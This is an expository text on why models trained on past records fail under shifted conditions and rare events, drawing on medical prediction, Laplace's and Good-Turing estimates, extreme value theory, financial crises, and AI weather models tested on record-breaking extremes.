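Developers who misidentify why a model fails may choose the wrong fix. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a new hospital. Its developers give more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, but this helps little because the problem is a difference in monitoring equipment. They needed to recalibrate the measurements. Training only on features with a stable link to the outcome, another proposed fix, also requires causal knowledge, because someone has to judge which links are stable.

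Selection alone can make asthma look protective. In another of Butler and colleagues' examples, heart failure and asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can put someone in hospital. A patient without asthma must have worse heart failure to be admitted. Hospital patients with asthma therefore tend to have milder heart failure and return to hospital less often.

Something similar may have contributed to the Pittsburgh rule, because that record also contained only admitted patients. If doctors admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia too mild for them to admit anyone else, part of the asthmatic patients' low death rate would reflect which patients were admitted. Caruana and colleagues' explanation is medically plausible, but it is impossible to tell from a table of asthma and deaths how much of the pattern came from intensive care and how much from admission. Cooper and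 colleagues ran a program that searches for causal graphs in the data, and some of its results suggested hidden variables. The program could not identify them, and the team used its output only to choose predictors for another model.

### When people act on predictions

Acting on a pattern can change the pattern, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past economic data depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old relationships are a poor guide to its effects.

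Suppose employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to prices and firms hire more people. In an invented economy, the unemployment rate U depends on inflation π and expected inflation πᵉ as follows, in percent:

$$U=5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^e)$$

Throughout the record, people expect inflation of 2 percent, and actual inflation varies a little around that. An analyst without data on expectations finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government permanently raises inflation to 6 percent, hoping to cut unemployment from 5 percent to 3 percent. This works until people come to expect 6 percent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 6 percent. Expected inflation was a hidden cause that happened to be constant in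 the record, and the policy changed it. How much this matters in a real case depends on whether people notice the policy and adjust to it.

In hospitals, acting on a prediction can make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

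The following figures are invented. Half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

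The AUC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the desired outcome less likely and the new policy gives it only to the group with the better prediction. Their proof assumes a model with one yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of patients, and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. The new policy does harm whenever it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The study used no patient data, so the results show that such harm is possible under ordinary conditions but not how often it happens.

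A good policy can lower a model's score. If doctors begin giving a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, those patients will have fewer heart attacks. Because the treatment works, the model then separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well, and its AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

Withholding treatment can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. Stem-cell transplant patients might fall below that cutoff, and their survival could worsen without ECMO. Even if ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no cases to show it.

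### What monitoring would show

Ordinary monitoring works best when the link has changed, nobody acts on the predictions, and the true outcomes soon become known. Anyone who checked the answers of Clark and colleagues' networks would have seen the AUC fall from 0.92 to 0.79. Counting watermarks would not have revealed the problem, because half the photographs had one in both tests and only the link between watermark and animal had changed.

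In the asthma example, a hospital that followed the patients it sent home would soon see the mistake, because about 30 of the first 100 would die, where the model predicted seven or eight deaths. But the Pittsburgh record counted patients as alive if they survived to discharge, so a monitoring system that used the same definition would count someone who died at home a week later as a survivor.

An average over all patients could also hide the deaths. If 5 percent of patients have asthma, the new policy raises the overall death rate from 11.8 to 12.9 percent. Among 1,000 patients, that is about 11 extra deaths, a difference that chance alone often produces. The hospital would need to examine asthmatic patients separately, which it might not do unless it already suspected a problem.

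When people act on predictions, calibration can reveal effects that the AUC misses. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if the new policy changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. At the cancer centre, the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent now do.

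The usual response to such a mismatch is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would predict 20 percent, the figures would match again, and the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that judge treatment to be futile and then learn from the deaths that follow its withdrawal. The paper suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. For this, the hospital would need to record when doctors followed a prediction.

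Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. But comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction can mislead, because other things may have changed at the same time. They think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues suggested a similar trial for pneumonia in 1997. Their trial would avoid the ethical problem of sending patients home at random, because doctors would still decide where to treat each patient.

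## Estimating the risk of events the record does not contain

Monitoring can detect a harm only after it has happened to someone, but hospitals, banks and drug companies often want to know how likely an event is before it first happens to them. A record without the event limits how frequent the event can be, provided that future occasions are like the recorded ones. It provides much less information about how bad the event would be.

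### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely an event is to happen again after it has happened n times in a row. His answer, which statisticians call the rule of succession, appears in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p on every occasion, the occasions are independent once p is fixed, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the event happens next time is then

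$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace put the beginning of history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, before his own time. The sun had risen on each of those days, so he offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed this bet, usually without quoting his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who knows what governs the days and seasons. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the example back to Hume and to the minister Richard Price. Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun return, and he warned that such calculations suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature". The rule therefore gives the probability for someone who knows only that the event has repeated. Knowing the cause can raise that probability, as astronomy does for sunrise,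 or lower it. For example, knowing that a farmer plans to slaughter a chicken lowers the probability that it will be fed tomorrow.

The rule gives less confidence about long runs. After n successes, the chance that the next k will all be successes is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). On Laplace's figures, the chance of another 4,000 years of daily sunrises is only 0.56, and the chance that the sun will rise every day for ever is zero, however long the record. Zabell explains that this probability was zero from the start, because spreading belief evenly over all values of p gives zero probability to the single value p = 1. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving that value some probability of its own. If "always" starts with a probability of one half and the other half is spread evenly, the probability of "always" after 1,000 successes is 99.9 percent. The same record can therefore leave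 a person certain that the pattern will eventually break or nearly certain that it never will, depending on their initial assumptions.

### The rule of three

Medical statisticians often avoid choosing a starting probability by asking how large a risk the record allows. If an event has probability p for each patient, and patients are independent, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

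$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact version for small early trials, which can easily produce no bad reactions even when the risk is considerable.

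In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 50 operations without cutting a bile duct can exclude only risks above about 6 percent, and a 6 percent rate would be alarming.

The bound is higher than a best estimate of the risk. If none of 167 patients reacts to a drug, the bound is 1.8 percent. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.6 percent for the next patient, and another standard starting assumption, from Jeffreys, gives 0.3 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that analysts should use everything they know, such as the reaction rates of similar drugs, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to a worse decision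 later. For example, a doctor who treats 1.8 percent as the new drug's risk might stay with an older drug known to harm 1 percent of patients, although the new one is probably safer.

Drug regulators use the rule of three to estimate the risk of side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since the estimate depends only on the size of the trial. It adds that the rule also works for subgroups. If no one in a trial of 3,000 people had the side effect, and 60 of them were over 80, the upper bound on the risk is 0.1 percent for the whole group but 5 percent for the over-80s.

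A small daily risk also adds up. After 1,000 days without an accident, a factory can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the daily risk. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the next year is 1 − 0.997³⁶⁵, or about 67 percent. Laplace's rule, which averages over all possible rates, gives 27 percent. Nearly three years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the next year will pass without one.

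### When the days are not alike

Both rules assume that the risk is the same every day and that the days are independent. The first assumption fails for Russell's chicken. After 1,000 feedings, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the chicken's risk of dying the next day. But the farmer kills chickens when they reach a certain weight, so the risk is near zero for most of the chicken's life and near one at the end.

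Laplace's kind of reasoning works under an assumption weaker than independence, called exchangeability. A person regards a sequence as exchangeable if they give the same probability to the same outcomes in any order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that someone who regards past and future cases as exchangeable will, under very mild conditions, come to expect future frequencies close to those already observed. Zabell considers this a solution to Hume's problem of induction. The proof shows that such a person would be inconsistent not to learn from experience, but it gives no reason to judge the cases exchangeable. A farmer would not judge a chicken's feedings and slaughter exchangeable, because 1,000 feedings may well precede the slaughter but cannot follow it. Laplace also saw this limit, and wrote that "the past can shed no light upon the future" if we change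 the coin at each throw.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. Ten thousand chickens living in one shed for 1,000 days provide ten million chicken-days, so the rule of three would put the upper bound on each bird's daily risk of death at three in ten million. That would be a fair figure for a cause that strikes birds separately, such as choking on a stone. But the farmer's decision kills all ten thousand on the same morning, so the record contains only one flock's worth of evidence about it.

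### Kinds of event nobody has seen

The methods described so far apply to events that someone has already named. A different method estimates the chance of meeting a kind of thing that is not on the list. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. Zabell (1991) describes the general problem, which statisticians call the sampling of species, and notes that attempts to solve it began with R. A. Fisher.

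Suppose a naturalist has caught 500 moths belonging to 60 species, and 20 of those species turned up only once. Imagine removing one moth from the collection and asking whether its species would have been new to the other 499. The answer is yes for exactly the 20 moths that are the only ones of their species. The share of such moths therefore estimates the chance that the next catch will be a new species:

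$$P(\text{next kind is new})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{20}{500}=4\%$$

Here N₁ is the number of kinds that appear once and n is the number of observations. The Good-Turing estimate requires neither a list of the missing kinds nor a guess at how many there are, which is why language researchers long used it to allow for words absent from their text collections.

The estimate assumes that the next moth comes from the same population as the others. If the naturalist moves the trap to another forest, the 4 percent no longer applies. The estimate also doesn't show what the new kind will be or how much it will matter. If a factory's log contains 500 stoppages, all of types that occurred at least twice, the estimated chance that the next stoppage will be of a new type is zero. That might be roughly right while the factory runs the same machines. But if it connects them to the internet, attackers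 can stop them in ways that were impossible when the log was kept, and nobody could have predicted this by counting rare stoppages.

### Sizes beyond the record maximum

Engineers who build flood walls know what kind of event they fear but have never seen one as large as the wall must withstand. Extreme value theory lets them extrapolate from the largest events they have measured. Its central result is that for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which independent measurements exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one family of curves:

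$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast the probability falls as the excess grows. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed a certain size. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further metre of water divides the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve.

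A hypothetical town has measured its river for 50 years. The water rose above 3 metres 100 times, the highest flood reached 5.2 metres, and the scale σ is half a metre. The council wants to know how often to expect the river to reach 6 metres.

| Shape ξ | Average time between floods above 6 metres |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4,800 years |
| 0 | 200 years |
| 0.1 | 55 years |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of an estimate of ξ is about 0.1. So if the best estimate is zero, the council can hardly tell from the data which of these three rows applies. The theory still helps the council, because it replaces a guess with a range and shows where the uncertainty comes from. Researchers have begun to use similar extrapolations to forecast rare behaviour in language models.

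All three rows assume that future floods will arise in the same way as those already measured. If rain caused every flood in the record, the fitted curve describes only floods caused by rain. A dam built upstream last year could burst and send down a wave whose height depends on the reservoir, and the 100 excesses contain no information about that reservoir. Good-Turing estimation fails in the same circumstances, because both methods extend a pattern produced by one set of mechanisms, and a new mechanism may not follow that pattern.

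### Taleb and Pilpel's regress

The town's engineers had to choose a family of curves before they could calculate how uncertain they were. Taleb and Pilpel (2004), in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, argue that this step often has no justification. To know whether a sample is large enough, one needs to know the probability distribution that produced it, since 30 observations are enough to identify some distributions and a million are too few for others. But usually one can learn the distribution only from the sample, a problem Taleb and Pilpel call a "severe regress loop".

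They illustrate it with four hidden generators of numbers. An observer sees only the numbers and tries to work out the generator's true average.

| Generator | What happens to the average of the observations |
|---|---|
| Bounded, such as a die | It soon settles near the true average |
| Gaussian, the bell curve | It settles fairly soon, because extreme values are too rare to matter |
| Gaussian with rare, very large jumps | It seems to settle, then moves a long way when a jump occurs |
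| So heavy-tailed that no true average exists | It never settles |

A trader who gains $1 on ordinary days and loses $5,000 on one day in 1,000, at random, loses about $4 a day on average. A 500-day record has a 61 percent chance of containing no such loss, in which case the trader appears to have a small, safe income. More generally, data from a process with rare jumps cannot be distinguished from data from one without them until the first jump occurs.

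Taleb and Pilpel calculate what an observer who already knows that jumps are possible can learn from a record that contains none. The observer can limit how often jumps occur, using a formula equivalent to the rule of three, but cannot limit their size, having never seen one. Because a tiny probability multiplied by an unlimited loss can produce any average, they conclude that the observer should suspend judgment about the average. They also reject safety margins. A trader willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of ruin gains nothing by making only bets with a calculated chance of one in a trillion if the calculation used the wrong kind of distribution.

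One example is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Its partners called the collapse a "ten sigma event", meaning a loss ten standard deviations from the average. Under a bell curve, the probability of a loss that large on any given day is less than one in 10²³. Anyone who had allowed even a one-in-a-million chance that the bell curve was the wrong model should have concluded after the loss that it was wrong.

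The argument is strongest where losses have no limit, as when someone has sold certain kinds of option. Elsewhere, people often know a limit from sources other than the record. A bank, for example, cannot lose more on a loan than it is owed. Taleb and Pilpel accept that such knowledge helps. They add that a million coin tosses alone could not rule out that the next toss will "explode like a nuclear bomb", though physics does rule it out. Their regress is therefore a problem for people who rely only on the record, and facts about the subject can end it, much as one would expect from Norton's material theory of induction.

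### Heavy tails in market data

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, looks for heavy tails in the prices of 43 shares indexes, currencies, metals and other traded assets. In a heavy tail that follows a power law, the probability of exceeding a large value x is

$$P(X>x)=K\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where K is a constant and α is the tail exponent, the reciprocal of ξ in extreme value theory. If α is 2, then events twice as large are always a quarter as common, whether the comparison is between losses of $1 million and $2 million or between $1 billion and $2 billion. Under a bell curve the ratio shrinks rapidly towards zero.

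Taleb measured how much the single most extreme day contributed to the sum of the fourth powers of daily price changes, a sum that gives great weight to extremes. For 10,000 days of data that follow a bell curve, that day's share should be about 0.6 percent. It was 79 percent for the S&P 500 stock index over 56 years and 94 percent for silver over 46 years. The same calculation for silver, done the day before its most extreme move, would have given an entirely different result.

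Large moves also had no typical size. Rises of more than five times the average daily move had a mean of 6.5 times that average, and rises of more than ten times had a mean of 13.9 times. A bank can therefore foresee a crisis and still prepare for one much smaller than the one that occurs. Taleb cites the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which expected a credit crisis but misjudged its depth.

Fitting a power law doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated risk is very sensitive to the exponent α. In Taleb's calculations, estimates of α from different samples had an average error of more than 1, and an even smaller change in α could increase the expected loss beyond a threshold more than tenfold. He raises the same objection to extreme value theory. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to the US Congress on a new office for monitoring financial risk,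 Taleb went further and said that nobody can measure the risk of extreme financial events. He added that publishing such measurements encourages people to take more risk, even when they know the numbers are unreliable.

### Testing the tail and limiting the loss

These risks can be measured to some extent, because models of the tail make predictions that can fail. Taleb himself used his data to reject the bell curve. If a bank's model implies losses of more than $1 million on 1 percent of days, the bank should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A year with ten or more would be strong evidence against the model, since a correct one would produce that many in only about three years out of 10,000. Engineers can also fit a flood curve to the first half of a record and check it against the second half, or combine the records of similar rivers to estimate the shape ξ more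 precisely.

These tests become weaker for rarer events. A bank would have to wait about 40 years on average to see a loss that should happen on one trading day in 10,000, and by then it would be trading different things. In a test that counts days with losses above $1 million, a $200 million loss counts the same as a $2 million loss. Tests can expose a bad model of the mechanisms in the record, but they cannot show that no mechanism is missing. A model can pass every test on past floods and still leave out the possibility that the new dam will burst.

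Taleb advises changing one's exposure to events missing from the record instead of trying to estimate their probability. An investor who keeps 90 percent of their money in short-term government debt and puts 10 percent into very risky assets can lose little more than that 10 percent, however the risky assets' returns are distributed, as long as the government repays its debt. Keeping spare capital has a similar effect, and Taleb compares it to having two kidneys. These measures reduce the harm even from mechanisms nobody has thought of, which a statistical estimate cannot do.

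Idle capital and insurance cost money, so deciding how much protection to buy still requires some estimate of probability. Someone who has no idea whether the chance of a disaster is one in 20 or one in 20,000 cannot say how much protection is worth buying. Taleb notes that even an insurer that caps each claim can face ruin when many capped claims arrive together. The American insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, needed a government rescue in September 2008 when those losses came all at once.

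### A hundred loans

This example combines a hidden common cause with a missing regime. A lender makes 100 one-year loans every year. In ordinary years, each borrower has a 4 percent chance of defaulting, independently of the others. In bad years, when unemployment is high, the chance is 54 percent. Each year has a 2 percent chance of being bad, independently of other years. The lender's records show which loans defaulted but not the state of the economy, which is the hidden common cause.

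The lender has kept records for 30 years. The chance that none of those years was bad is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. Suppose none was. An analyst finds a default rate of about 4 percent in 3,000 loans and checks whether the loans are independent by comparing the number of defaults from year to year. The number varies about as much as it would if the loans were independent, because in ordinary years they are.

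The lender now wants to sell a security that pays in full unless more than 20 of the 100 loans default. Treating the defaults as independent with probability 0.04, the analyst calculates

$$P(\text{more than 20 defaults})=\sum_{k=21}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.04)^k(0.96)^{100-k}\approx 4\times10^{-10}$$

or about 4 in 10 billion. In truth, more than 20 loans will almost certainly default in any bad year and almost never in an ordinary one, so the probability is about 2 percent. The analyst has underestimated it by a factor of nearly 50 million.

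A record that included a bad year would help much less than one might expect if the analyst pooled all the loans.

| What the analyst knows | Estimated chance of more than 20 defaults |
|---|---|
| 30 ordinary years | 4 in 10 billion |
| 29 ordinary years and one bad one, pooled into a single default rate of 5.7% | 2 in 10 million |
| The true rates and how often bad years come | 2 in 100 |

In the middle row, the record includes the previously missing regime, but the analyst still ignores what the loans have in common. Sorting the defaults by year would correct this, because one year would have about 54 defaults and the others about four each.

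The rare years hardly affect the lender's average loss, since the true long-run default rate is 5 percent and the rate in the clean record is 4 percent. In Taleb and Pilpel's classification this is a bounded generator, the easiest case, because the number of defaults cannot exceed 100. That is right about the average, but it would give false comfort to a buyer of the security, whose return depends entirely on the rare years.

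The rule of three would have served the analyst better, as long as the analyst counted years rather than loans. Thirty years without a bad one give an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the chance of a bad year, so the record is consistent with a failure rate of 2 percent. Treating the 3,000 loans as independent evidence hides this. But to apply the rule to years, the analyst must already have considered that a bad year could happen.

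### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks built securities by pooling thousands of American mortgages and dividing the payments into slices called tranches. The junior tranches absorbed the first losses, and the senior ones lost money only if losses were very large. Rating agencies gave most of the senior tranches their top grade, triple-A.

Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain how pooling risky loans produces securities that look safe. Suppose two bonds each promise $1 and each have a 10 percent chance of paying nothing. A bank pools them and creates a junior tranche, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche, which fails only if both do. The senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing if the defaults are independent, but a 10 percent chance, the same as either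 bond alone, if the bonds always default together. The junior tranche has a 19 percent chance of failing under independence, but the bank can pool two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds and divide them again. The new senior tranche then appears to have a 3.6 percent chance of failing. Each round depends more heavily on the assumption of independence, so the effect of a small error in the assumed correlation grows. The paper cites an estimate that about 60 percent of such products worldwide had a triple-A rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

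The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. It downgraded 73 percent of the 2006 triple-A group to junk, the range of grades for speculative investments. More than 80 percent of the top-rated securities that banks had built by pooling tranches a second time also ended up as junk.

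The agencies' models included house prices and did not assume that mortgages were fully independent. According to the Commission, Moody's ran each pool through 1,250 economic scenarios. House prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average across the scenarios, and the model gave little weight to a steep nationwide fall. The United States had not had such a fall since the Great Depression. The record therefore included the common cause, house prices, but over too narrow a range.

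The loans had changed as well. Many subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit histories, had a low interest rate for two years and then a much higher one. Borrowers commonly expected to refinance before the increase, but lenders would allow this only if the house had kept its value. While prices rose, few such borrowers defaulted, so the loans looked sound in the record. Anyone who read the contracts could see that a fall in prices would leave a great many borrowers unable to refinance at the same time. The investor Michael Burry read them and made a fortune betting against the securities.

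The failure also had causes that were not statistical. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. The Commission blamed this pressure, along with a shortage of staff and resources. Many loan applications also contained false incomes. Better models of rare events would not have fixed either problem, and it is hard to say how much of the 83 percent each cause explains.

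### The peso problem

Economists have long known that an event missing from the record can distort studies of the past as well as forecasts. Mexico kept its currency fixed at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 to 1976, yet in the early 1970s peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The record up to then made it look as if investors were passing up an easy profit. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and within weeks it lost more than a third of its value.

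Investors had apparently been demanding compensation for a devaluation that had not yet happened. If they thought the currency had a 5 percent chance each year of losing 40 percent of its value, they would need about two percentage points of extra interest to break even. With that yearly risk, there was a 32 percent chance that 22 years would pass without a devaluation, and an economist who studied those years would wrongly conclude that investors kept making the same mistake. The term "peso problem" now covers any case in which a sample lacks a rare event that people reasonably expected.

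Interest rates on the peso thus contained information about a regime missing from the exchange-rate record. An analyst can sometimes use market prices as evidence about events that have never occurred. The extra interest may also compensate investors for other risks, however, so it does not translate directly into a probability. The method works only if enough traders know about the danger. Until 2007, investors accepted yields on triple-A mortgage securities only slightly above those on other very safe bonds, so an analyst would have found almost no warning in those prices.

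## AI weather models tested on extremes beyond their training data

Weather researchers can test how a model handles extremes missing from its training data, whereas nobody can rerun the American mortgage market with a housing crash added to the rating agencies' data. One test is to delete the strongest storms from the training data, train the model again, and check how it forecasts storms of that kind. Another is to compare forecasts on days when the weather breaks local records. Both tests concern gray swans, events that are physically possible and foreseeable in kind but absent from the record, such as a cyclone stronger than any in a model's training data.

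### Two ways to forecast the weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather around the world. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in what nobody measured. As Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the method, a neural network N takes the state of the atmosphere x at time t and predicts the state a fixed step later, usually 6 to 24 hours:

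$$x(t+\Delta t)=N_\theta\big(x(t)\big)$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions match about 40 years of data as closely as possible. To forecast ten days ahead, the model repeatedly uses its own output as the next input. A physics-based model instead calculates each step from equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which still apply when temperatures exceed the record. But physics-based models also use approximate formulas for processes too small for their grid, such as single thunderstorms, and a formula that works well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

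### Deleting the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion experiment on FourCastNet, one of the first of the current AI weather models. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 to 5. The team counted a storm as Category 5, the highest, if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random numbers, for 25 models in all.

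| Training data | What the team deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of the data at random, sparing all strong tropical storms | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong storms | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Much too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Such moments in the tropical Western Pacific | In that ocean, weaker than with the full data but much better than with no strong storms |
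| No strong North Atlantic storms | Such moments in the tropical North Atlantic | The same, for the North Atlantic |

Each training sample covers the whole globe at one moment, so deleting every sample with a strong storm somewhere in the tropics removed a quarter of the data.

The test cases were 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The team ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm. One storm was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. With the full training data, Lee's pressure dropped below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts, although about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered in every forecast, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate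 Category 3 storm.

The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm intensified for about a day, then its intensification slowed sharply near the limit of the training data, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the models predicted that it would weaken towards pressures in their training data. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable and was about to break down.

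Standard scores did not reveal this problem. The models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on ordinary cases but behave very differently in conditions missing from one model's training data. Checking the 255 forecasts of Lee for disagreement would not have revealed the problem either, because they all made the same mistake.

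The random deletions left a training set with the same size and mix of seasons as the one used for the models that failed. Models trained on it forecast Category 5 storms about as well as those trained on the full data, so the failure was not simply due to having less data.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

Deleting the strong storms of only one ocean from the training data did much less harm. The models still predicted that every Category 5 test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. They had evidently learned something about strong storms in one ocean that applied in another.

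The training set with no strong tropical storms still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these were no substitute. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from moist air that rises and condenses, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. A midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its very low pressure often comes with light winds. Checking the range of each variable would therefore not have revealed that strong tropical cyclones were missing, because the training data included pressures of 970 hPa, but never together with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

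Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law of physics. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the pressure difference that pulls air towards a cyclone's centre approximately balances the outward effects of the air's rotation around the centre and of the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The models trained on the full data still forecast these storms fairly well. They seem to have succeeded because their training data included similar storms,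 not because they had learned the mechanics of a cyclone. The team doubts that enforcing the equation would have fixed the forecasts of the models trained without strong storms.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Training each network took about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models take much more computing power to train. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same basic way, but the researchers call the wider implications speculative.

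*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a different type of model, a program that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the program still produced storms beyond the boundary they had set. However, they gave it the first hours of rain from each withheld storm and set it to generate an extreme one, whereas a forecaster has to work out whether a storm will become extreme.

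### Records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used records that occurred naturally instead of deleting extremes from the training data. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On land in 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell is counted separately at each time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands of records.

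Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But in record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, with the largest advantage in short forecasts. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

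The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their predictions had "an implicit (soft) cap" at some local value. They see this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

### Could a perfect forecast show the same pattern?

Two later studies dispute that interpretation. The three AI models each give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average error. When the error is squared, the best single forecast is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. That average is less extreme than many of the outcomes, so even an ideal forecast of this type will be too low on days picked because they turned out very hot.

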